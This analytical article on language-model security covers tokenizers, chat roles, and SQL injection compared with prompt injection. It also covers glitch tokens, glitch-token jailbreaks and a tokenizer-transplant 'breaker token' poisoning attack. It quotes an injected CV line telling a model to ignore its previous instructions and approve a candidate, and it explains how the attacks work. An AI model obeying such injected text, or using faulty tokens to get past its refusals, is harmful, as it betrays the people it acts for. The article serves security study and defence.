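# Genuine security vulnerabilities in language models, and how they differ from prompt manipulation

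## How a model reads text, and what counts as a vulnerability

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots on these models and increasingly connect them to email, files, web browsers and command lines. People have made chatbots misbehave since the systems first appeared, mostly through careful wording. For example, a user might set up a role-play or claim to be a researcher to get the model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, which is more like persuading a person than breaking into a computer.

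Security engineers use the word vulnerability narrowly, for a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules, for instance by reading another person's files. Language models and the software around them have such flaws too. Telling these flaws apart from persuasion requires some knowledge of how text gets into a model and what engineers mean by their terms.

### From characters to the next token

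A model computes with numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a few bytes, and each has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens.

Most modern tokenizers choose their tokens by byte-pair encoding, an old compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to language. Translation systems of the time typically knew 30,000 to 50,000 words and fell back on a dictionary for anything rarer. The new procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this as often as the designer likes. The toy example in the paper learns from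 four words, *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, with a dot to mark the end of a word. Four merges are enough to cut *lower*, which is not in the sample, into two sensible pieces:

| Merge | lowest | newer | wider | lower (new word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · | l o w e r · |
| r + · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· | l o w e r· |
| l + o | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· | lo w e r· |
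| lo + w | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· | low e r· |
| e + r· | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· | low er· |

Each merge joins a pair that occurs twice in the four sample words. Real tokenizers learn far more merges. [One early tokenizer learned 59,500](#), which would be typical of the first systems. Common words end up as one token, while rare words take several.

How text is split into tokens matters because the model receives only token numbers, not letters. Tang and colleagues report that a model asked about "fort awesome" described an icon library. Without the space, the string became a single token, and the model described a game about building forts. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) explain that such "glitch tokens" arise because developers train the tokenizer separately from the model and on less text, so some tokens rarely appear in the model's training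 data.

Take the message *The lower shelf is*. A tokenizer might turn it into five tokens, *The*, *low*, *er*, *shelf* and *is*. Each token's number selects one row of a large table, and that row, a list of numbers whose values come from training, is the token's embedding. The layers of the network combine the five rows and produce a new list of numbers, $h$, for the last position. The model then compares $h$ with an output embedding for every token in the vocabulary. If $e_i$ is the output embedding of token $i$, its score is $z_i = e_i \cdot h$, and the scores become probabilities:

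$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

*Empty* might get a probability of 0.4 and *full* 0.2, with a much smaller probability for each of the other tokens. The software around the model picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. When the software draws at random, the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next.

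### Special tokens and roles

A chatbot has to distinguish between several speakers, but the model receives only one sequence of tokens. Developers therefore add special tokens to the vocabulary by hand and reserve them for control, such as marking the start of a text or the end of a speaker's turn.

Code called a chat template joins the messages in a conversation into one sequence, with control tokens between them. In Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library for running open models, an application supplies the messages as a list, each with content and a role: *system* for directions on how the model should act, *user* for the person typing, and *assistant* for the model. The control tokens differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses one to open a user's message and another to close it, while Zephyr-7B uses a separate token for each speaker.

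Results from tools enter the same sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* gives an example in which a user asks for 2 times 3 and the assistant responds with a request to call a function named *multiply*. The answer comes back as a message with the role *tool* and the content 6. The model only produces text in an agreed format, and the application has to act on that text. If the tool were a mail reader, the tool message would contain a stranger's email instead of the 6.

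Roles are also ranked. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony format puts system messages first when instructions conflict, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. OpenAI (2024) specified that, for its own models, the application sets the role label and the model does not generate it. An email that arrives in a tool message therefore has the lowest rank. But the model receives all the messages as one sequence and has to learn through training to apply the ranking. The labels also need protection, since Land and Bartolo found tokenizers that accept special tokens typed as ordinary text.

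### What security engineers promise to protect

Computer security protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read data, integrity means that only people with permission can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms at least one of these three properties, or a behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, "explicit or implicit". An exploit is an input or procedure that uses the weakness repeatably.

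*Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a long-standing centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as causes of vulnerabilities, along with programming errors. This matters for models because an application can combine two sound components in a way that creates a vulnerability.

Some definitions are much broader. One definition in the *vulnerability* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, covers any software flaw that causes "an unintended behavior". Every nonsensical answer from a chatbot would then count as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's rules advise against counting behaviour with no security impact, and this narrower definition is more useful for language models, which produce unintended text every day. The same rules forbid deciding a case solely on the basis that the product uses AI.

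Whether an attack exploits a vulnerability also depends on where the system's security boundaries are. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. In Windows, the separation between two users' accounts is a security boundary, so neither user may read or alter the other's data without authorisation. The separation between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, is not a security boundary, because an administrator can switch off the protections. Microsoft also lists features that make attacks harder without stopping them all, and by default it does not issue security updates when someone bypasses one. Similarly, the CVE Program usually does not count a bypass alone as a vulnerability when the detection technique is "inherently imperfect", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective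 or its implementation has a specific flaw.

### When data runs as a command

SQL injection is the classic case of a broken boundary. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. Suppose a bank's website asks for a customer's name and pastes it between quotation marks:

```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data
WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

An attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` into the name field. The pasted result is now a different command:

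```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data
WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, every row satisfies the condition and the database returns every customer's balance. This is a loss of confidentiality, and other injected commands can alter or delete records.

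Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. In a parameterised query, the developer writes `WHERE user_name = ?`, and the program supplies the name afterwards as a value. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web-security organisation, explains that the database, given the same malicious input, then looks for a customer whose name is the entire string. Some parts of a query, such as table names, cannot be parameters. OWASP advises taking table names from the program's own code or checking them against a fixed list.

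MySQL, a widely used database system, has offered this separation, which completely prevents SQL injection, since 2004. Developers still failed to use it, and attackers used SQL injection against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. In response, the US agencies CISA and the FBI issued an alert to software manufacturers, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). It recommended parameterised queries over filters for suspicious input, which attackers can frequently bypass.

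### The confused deputy

The attacker in the bank example has no access to the database, but gets the website to use its own access. Security engineers call a program used this way a confused deputy, after a story told by the programmer Norm Hardy.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the story of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

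Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy preferred to replace bare file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

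A model that reads documents for someone else can be tricked into misusing that person's authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has used the recruiter's authority to approve their own interview.

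### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The hidden line in the CV is a prompt injection. If a user typed the same words to get round a chatbot's refusals, they would be part of a jailbreak. People often confuse the two, as Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish them by how the text is put together. Prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking is an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into the model.

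A jailbreak differs from the CV case in who is harmed and whose authority the attacker uses. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has only their own authority. The output may break the model maker's rules or seriously harm people outside the conversation, for example by helping someone build a weapon. In the CV case, a stranger steers a system that acts on the recruiter's behalf, and the recruiter bears the loss despite having done nothing wrong.

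A prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email or file that the model reads for someone other than the attacker. A user can also inject text directly, for example by typing instructions that override those of the company running a chatbot. The model then treats the user's text as if it had the company's authority. Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap in one attack, since an email may include a jailbreak to keep the model from refusing the email's instructions. The companies that receive reports of prompt injection disagree about whether it is a vulnerability.

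### Four questions for each case

The distinctions above come down to four questions, which apply equally to a strange token, a crashed server and a stolen email.

1. Does the fault lie in the trained model, in the software that runs it, or in the application around it? The running software includes the tokenizer, the chat template and the server. The application determines whose text goes in and what the output can set off. In the bank example the fault lay in the application, and its developers could repair it without touching the database. A fault in a trained model may need new training, which few of the companies using that model can do themselves.

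2. Does the attacker gain data, actions or service they had no right to, or only odd text in their own session? A string that makes a chatbot babble at the person who typed it takes nothing from anyone. If the same string stops a server that other people are using, it has damaged availability. The CVE Program generally leaves out brute-force floods of traffic, so a single request that brings down a server is a much clearer case than a million ordinary ones.

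3. Does the input work through its meaning or through a mechanism indifferent to meaning? Rewording gives a rough test. The candidate's hidden line could take countless other forms and still work, which is why David C warns against blocking known phrases. The quotation mark in the SQL attack has no such freedom: it works because of its place in the grammar of the command. Many attacks on connected models combine the two, with a persuasive sentence to steer the model and an ordinary software flaw to carry the data out.

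4. How repeatable is it, and can it be fixed? The SQL attack works every time until someone repairs the code, and then it stops. Attacks on models often have only an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which they achieve their goal. A low rate is little comfort when an attacker can keep trying, and Willison, in *Prompt injection*, calls 99% protection a failing grade in application security. David C expects that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because a model has no equivalent of the parameterised query: instructions and data both reach it as tokens from which to predict the next one.

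## SolidGoldMagikarp and other tokens that models never learned

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in early 2023, during an AI safety research programme. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) describes the tool they were building, which searches for the input most likely to make a model produce a given output. The tool relies on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To check this, they sorted all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, into clusters of neighbours. They then looked at the token nearest the centre of each cluster to see what the cluster was about.

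The same few strings kept turning up, including `SolidGoldMagikarp`, `TheNitromeFan` and `cloneembedreportprint`, and they had nothing to do with the clusters. Rumbelow and Watkins found little explanation in web searches, so they tried ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". For `TheNitromeFan`, it answered "182".

Rumbelow and Watkins switched to a version of GPT-3 whose settings they could control, and the results got stranger. Some replies were evasions such as "I can't hear you", while others spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter. When asked to repeat `StreamerBot`, the model replied "You're a jerk." For `guiActiveUn`, it replied "You are a banana" about half the time and "You are not a robot" the other half. The software was set to pick the most probable token every time, which should have produced the same text on every run. They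 guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors changed which one ranked highest.

To find the rest, they had GPT-3 repeat every token in the vocabulary and discarded those it repeated correctly. They then had ChatGPT repeat the remaining few thousand in lists of fifty, which left 374. Of these, 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as `bsite`, which ChatGPT turned into "website", and `ignty`, which it turned into "sovereignty". The other 133 were truly weird. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although the older GPT-3 models still behaved abnormally.

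Many of the strings looked like scraps of text from the web. `BuyableInstoreAndOnline` and `inventoryQuantity` probably came from the back ends of online shops, and others from Reddit threads or the logs of online games. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that these pages were in the tokenizer's training data but missing from the models'.

### How a token goes untrained

Byte-pair encoding adds a token to the vocabulary when its parts occur together often enough in the tokenizer's sample of text. It doesn't check whether the string means anything or appears in many documents. In the published tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document, which repeated a run of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. The procedure also keeps every intermediate token. GPT-2's vocabulary includes `TheNitrome`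 because it was a step towards building `TheNitromeFan`, and text that contains the full name never produces the shorter token.

Developers then fix the vocabulary and train the model, often on different or more carefully filtered text. At each training step, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct token more probable. This process adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. If it never does, the embedding stays near its random starting values, or shrinks if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that pulls all the numbers slightly towards zero at each step.

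The output embedding has a different history. With $h$ again the list of numbers that the model computes for the last position, and $p_i$ the probability it gives to token $i$, one step of the simplest training method changes the output embeddings by

$$\Delta e_i = \begin{cases} \eta\,(1-p_i)\,h & \text{if } i \text{ is the correct token} \\ -\eta\, p_i\, h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The correct token moves towards $h$ and all the others move away. A token that is never correct only ever moves away, so its score $e_i \cdot h$ ends up very low for almost any text. This explains why GPT-3 could not repeat the strings. The input embedding told the rest of the network next to nothing, and the output embedding made the right answer nearly impossible to produce. The model also had no letters to fall back on.

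This explanation can be tested on models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. Land and Bartolo checked the thousand or so most suspicious tokens in each of several models with vocabularies of about 50,000. They confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model. OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but different training text, had nearly 180. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. `SolidGoldMagikarp` was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

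### Three ways to find them

Running a repetition test on every token is slow, so the detection methods try to guess where to look. Land and Bartolo start from the embeddings. In models with separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, since weight decay leaves unused ones near zero. In models that use one table for both, they average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused into a reference vector $u$, and compute for each token its cosine distance, a measure of how far two vectors point in different directions:

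$$C_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\|e_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

A small distance means training pushed the token in the same direction as the unused ones. Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% with prompts that repeat the token's string, which makes a normal token almost certain to come next. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% throughout. For OLMo, they also ran the test on nearly the whole vocabulary and found 191 such tokens, 175 of which the 2% shortcut had caught.

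In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the broader set of tests that later work uses, in which a model must repeat a string, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tests, and found 7,895 across seven models. Glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space, so their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its nearest neighbours there, splits the resulting network into clusters and tests each cluster for glitch tokens. It keeps the suspicious clusters and repeats the process until nothing changes. GlitchHunter took about a fifth as long as a full search, which typically ran for more than a week, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens.

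Both methods assume that glitch tokens have unusual embeddings. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look at the model's predictions instead. When the model has to repeat a normal token, nearly all the probability falls on one answer, while a glitch token spreads it over many. Entropy measures the spread:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t)$$

Here $P(v \mid t)$ is the probability of answering with token $v$ when the prompt contains $t$. From a starting token $t_0$, the program computes the gradient, the direction in embedding space in which entropy rises fastest, and uses it to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

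$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0) \cdot (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimated entropy and continues from the one whose actual entropy is highest. A candidate counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it exactly under three differently worded prompts. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 candidates qualified.

### How many there are depends on the test

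In 2024 Land and Bartolo estimated that severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Developers have since replaced most of the models they examined. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues ran the three tests on every token of ten open models, including some from 2026, and found that between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary failed at least one. Percentages calculated from their counts for five of the models show how much the definition matters:

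| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repeating | Fails repeating or spelling | Fails any of the three | Failures due to counting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 29.5% |

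The last column gives the share of each model's glitch tokens that the model can repeat and spell but whose characters it cannot count. This share ranges from 15% to 29% across the ten models. Calling these tokens unlearned overstates the problem, because counting characters is awkward for any system that never receives individual characters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures must have something to do with the particular token. They are probably right, but the reason may be that long or foreign strings are harder to count.

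Even the repetition column is far above the 2024 estimate. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, has a vocabulary of the same size but fails the repetition test on 11,733 tokens, about twenty times as many. The number of unlearned tokens probably did not grow that much between two closely related models. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, which capped their count, and they included a token only if the model had almost no chance of giving the right answer. Tang and colleagues count any wrong answer, so their figure includes many tokens that the model learned partly or poorly. Their figure also depends on how capable the model is. The 70B version of Llama fails on over 25% fewer tokens than the 8B version with the same vocabulary.

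### Repair by cutting the text differently

A repair has to make the model recognise "fortawesome" without changing the string. The model recognised the icon library when the name had a space in it, so the information was in the model, but the single token didn't retrieve it. A user could add the space by hand, but software that looks up product names or runs code needs the exact string.

Tang and colleagues first tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the tokenizer leaves those strings in smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but the total number of failures went up because other words need the same merges. In Qwen, `rastructure` is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build `Infrastructure`, which the model handles well. Without the rule, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure"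 into three tokens and the model failed the tests on it.

Their program GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and changes its output. For each known glitch token, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that produce exactly the same bytes, including combinations that the tokenizer itself would never choose. It shortlists up to eight candidates and discards any that fail a basic version of the three tests. Twelve further test prompts then give each remaining candidate a score:

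$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

$N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of prompts that used to fail and now succeed, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number that used to succeed and now fail, $m_+$ the number that succeeded before the change, and $\Delta$ the number of extra tokens. Suppose a token fails on six of the twelve prompts, and splitting it into three pieces fixes all six without breaking any others. This split scores 0.5 minus 0.005, or 0.495, which is above the required minimum of 0.05. If the best candidate also passes four new prompts, GlitchPatch stores it in a table. When the glitch token later appears in an input, the software replaces its number with those of the new pieces before the model runs. For "fortawesome", this restores the answer about the icon library without changing the text.

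This fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average and brought the share of failing tokens down from 14.9% to 2.3%. Normal tokens keep their numbers, so the swap cannot break them. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, 5% of the glitch tokens were single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens could replace. The table works for only one version of a model, so anyone who retrains the model has to build a new table. Building one took between 20 minutes and two hours on eight graphics processors.

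Other repairs change the model itself. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small extra branches to some of the model's layers, which switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token. The paper reports fixing 86.9% of such tokens, while Tang and colleagues measured 70.7% for the same method. The two groups used different models and somewhat different tests, so the ranking is somewhat uncertain. GlitchPatch has the practical advantage that an operator can install or remove it without changing the model.

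### Wrong answers without an attacker

Glitch tokens matter most to people who have never heard of them. Tang and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and put them into three everyday tasks: answering a question about something whose name contained the token, copying a sentence exactly, and completing code that used the token as a name.

| Task | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy with GlitchPatch |
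|---|---|---|
| Question about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Exact copy of a sentence | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Code using the name | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 67.8% |

The text and the model are the same before and after the repair, so the gain of about 23 percentage points is a fair estimate of the damage the faulty tokens cause. Some of the remaining errors would presumably occur with ordinary names too. The copying errors are the most troubling for a business, because a program that passes a customer's name or a product code through a model relies on getting it back unchanged.

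But most text contains none of these strings. In four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, only 1.9% of all questions contained a glitch token, although 7.6% of those in the programming benchmark did. GlitchPatch made a substitution in 489 answers across the ten models and changed the result in seven of them, five for the better. In 2024, Li and colleagues classed more than 2% of all tokens in three large conversation datasets as glitch tokens, which would put one in almost every paragraph. The problem is much rarer for current models, and it mostly affects people who work with unusual names and identifiers.

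### The newest commercial models

Tang and colleagues also write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They did not test these models, whose weights are not public, but cite one forum post for each. Only the post about GPT-5 clearly describes a glitch token.

In that post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and got a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Finke had found the Abkhaz token using gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation confirms that the model's tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, and Finke reports that GPT-5 uses that vocabulary too. Anyone can therefore search the open model for tokens likely to cause errors in the closed ones.

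The Abkhaz token is not a typical untrained token, however. The model's answer was wrong but close in meaning, so it must have learned something about the word. Finke found tokens of this kind among those with unusually long embeddings and could not explain why, whereas Land and Bartolo's method looks for short embeddings. The vocabulary also contains Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. GPT-5 recognised several of them, which means that they occurred in its training text and are not glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a small Qwen model, in which groups of objectionable words stand out because the training text contained too many of them.

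The evidence for glitch tokens in GPT-6 is a bug report about an "infinite token repetition loop". This is weak evidence unless someone can identify the string that triggers the loop, because models also fall into such loops on ordinary words. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had printed "are" about a thousand times in its reasoning. Someone replied that this was a known problem that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex. Lack of training cannot be the reason, since "are" is one of the most common words in English.

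The post about Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes an unfinished message in plain English, not a glitch token. The model continued the message as if it were the user. Glitch tokens persist in recent open models, as Tang and colleagues' own tests show, and at least one affected GPT-5. The sources they cite do not establish that glitch tokens affect GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

### A defect without a victim

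Glitch tokens are mainly a fault of the trained model, although a mismatch with the tokenizer causes them. Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models share a tokenizer, but only about a third of the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues found in them were common to both. An operator can still repair most of the damage in the software that runs the model, as GlitchPatch does, without retraining it.

Someone who types such a token into a chatbot gains very little. GPT-3 insulted the person who had asked for the string, and neither Rumbelow and Watkins nor Finke obtained another user's data or made a system do anything they weren't authorized to make it do. The closest thing to a loss is computing time, since Li and colleagues found that replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal ones. But a user can waste computing time just by asking for a long essay.

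A glitch token works more like the quotation mark in an SQL attack than like a persuasive prompt. It causes a fault because its number selects a badly trained row in a table. Rewording the request around it makes little difference, but adding a single space can make the fault disappear. The effect is also repeatable. Tang and colleagues get the same failures on every run when the software always picks the most probable token. When GPT-3's answers did vary, they changed from one wrong answer to another.

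Under the CVE Program's definition, an untrained token is a defect but not yet a vulnerability, because no attacker compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. The corrupted names and broken code are real harm, but they occur without anyone having to exploit the bug. The classification could change if someone adds such a token to a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, or deliberately plants a faulty token in a model.

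## Attacks built from faulty tokens

Anyone who can type a prompt can use the glitch tokens that training left behind by accident. An attacker who can also write to a model's files, or publish files that other people download, can plant a faulty token. Researchers have tried both approaches.

### Glitch tokens in harmful requests

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, a USENIX Security paper, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether glitch tokens could get models to produce unsafe answers. They report that simple methods were enough. The effect carried over to other model families, models with other tokenizers, commercial systems and moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content.

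The researchers then built two programs, GlitchQuiz to find glitch tokens and GlitchEdit to repair them. GlitchEdit needs no training. It mixes each glitch token's embedding with those of normal tokens nearby, which lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. The researchers reported their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

A rate of 96% would mean that safety training hardly ever held. Two months later, most of the same researchers got a much lower figure in the GlitchPatch paper. There, Tang and colleagues gave each of three models 1,000 harmful requests containing a glitch token, which they drew at random from all those they had found in that model. Another model judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators in 93% of the 100 cases they checked. The table gives the share of unsafe answers without any repair and with three different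 ones:

| Model | No repair | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The GlitchPatch paper describes this as reproducing the earlier findings, but 23.4% is only about a quarter of 96.36%. The choice of tokens may explain some of the gap, because a random draw includes many mild cases, such as tokens that fail only the counting test, whereas an attacker would keep the tokens that work best.

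The number of attempts also affects the success rate. If each token had an independent 23.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 12 of them on the same request would succeed about 96% of the time. Real attempts on one request are not independent, but the calculation shows that both figures could describe much the same weakness. The GlitchPatch test also cut answers off after 64 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful text. The abstract of the USENIX study does not define its unsafe rate or give the number of attempts per request, so any explanation of the gap is a guess.

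Neither the GlitchPatch paper nor the USENIX abstract gives a baseline for its figure showing how often the same requests succeed without glitch tokens. This is a serious omission because models answer some harmful requests anyway, and trivial changes to a prompt's formatting can make some models answer more of them.

In the repaired runs, GlitchPatch left the wording of each request unchanged, yet the unsafe rate fell by 17 percentage points. Most of the unsafe answers therefore depended on how the tokenizer cut the text. But the papers do not show how much a glitch token adds to a plain harmful request, because the plain request's unsafe rate is unknown and could be higher or lower than 6.1%.

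GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit across the paper's ten models (71% against 58%), but left nearly twice as many unsafe answers. A model's ability to repeat or spell a token is evidently a poor guide to whether that token weakens its refusals.

The transfer between models is even harder to explain, because a different tokenizer will often split the same string differently and so avoid the badly trained embedding. The string might also be a faulty token in the second model, since developers train tokenizers on similar web text. Or it might confuse the second model just because it is rare and meaningless, in which case the attack is an ordinary jailbreak with odd wording. Testing rare strings made of normal tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

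In either case the attacker is a user with only their own authority, so a glitch token in a harmful request is a jailbreak. To defend against it, an operator can list a model's glitch tokens in advance and replace them, but no such list exists for persuasive stories.

### A token that waits for a transplant

Developers who work with open models often combine them. Models from different families usually have different vocabularies, so a developer may first add tokens from one model (the donor) to the other (the base), which is known as a tokenizer transplant. The base has no embeddings for the new tokens, so tools such as mergekit-tokensurgeon calculate them without any training.

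Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, found a way to abuse this calculation. They add a single token, which they call a breaker token, to the donor and design its embedding themselves. The donor almost never produces the token and scores about the same as before on standard tests. After the transplant, the base may produce it in every reply.

The calculation relies on tokens that both models already have. Let $d_j$ be the embedding of shared token $j$ in the donor and $b_j$ its embedding in the base. For a token that only the donor has, with embedding $x_d$, the tool picks a few shared tokens and finds coefficients $\beta_j$ that approximately rebuild $x_d$ from them. It then uses the same coefficients in the base:

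$$x_d \approx \sum_j \beta_j d_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat{x}_b = \sum_j \beta_j b_j$$

If a new word lies halfway between two shared words in the donor, the tool puts it halfway between them in the base. This is a reasonable guess for ordinary words. But the two models learned their embeddings separately, so the same combination of shared words can give an unremarkable embedding in one model and an extreme embedding in the other.

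Imagine two tiny models whose embeddings have only two numbers each. In both, the list $h$ that the model computes for the next position is usually about (4, 0), so only the first number in a token's embedding affects its score. The attacker picks two shared tokens and the coefficients 5 and −5:

| Token | Embedding in donor | Score in donor | Embedding in base | Score in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
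| Shared token A | (1, 0.2) | 4 | (0.9, 0.1) | 3.6 |
| Shared token B | (1, 0) | 4 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| Added token, 5A − 5B | (0, 1) | 0 | (4, 0) | 16 |

In the donor, A and B differ only in the second number, so the added token scores 0. In the base, they differ in the first number, and five times that difference gives the added token a score far above those of the other two tokens. If these three were the only tokens, the added one would have a probability of 0.9% in the donor and over 99.9% in the base.

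With real models, Liu and colleagues run both the donor and the base on public text and choose coefficients that point the new base embedding towards the base's average $h$. They also penalise donor embeddings that point in the directions where the donor's $h$ varies most. The attacker can choose the string that the token prints, such as an insult, gibberish or a hidden mark.

The attacker can read the public weights of both models but changes only the donor's tokenizer and the one added embedding. The victim's computer, the base model and the transplant tool do not change until the victim runs the tool.

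### How often the breaker works

Liu and colleagues measured the share of replies in which the token appeared at least once. They tested 20 combinations of donor and base, drawn from five small models, on 256 prompts from each of three sets: general instructions, reading questions and maths problems. In ten of the combinations, the token appeared in at least half of the base's replies to one of the sets and in no more than 5% of the donor's replies to any set.

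The result depended heavily on which models were paired. Qwen2-0.5B produced the token in at least 98% of its replies when Ministral-3B was the donor, but in fewer than 2% when the donor was Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers extended their tests to 65 pairs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Adding an arbitrary token does not have this effect. For two of the pairs, Liu and colleagues also tried tokens with random embeddings, some of them several times longer than normal. The base models never produced these tokens, whereas the breaker tokens reached 65% and 100% in the same pairs. This comparison is more convincing than those in either glitch-token study.

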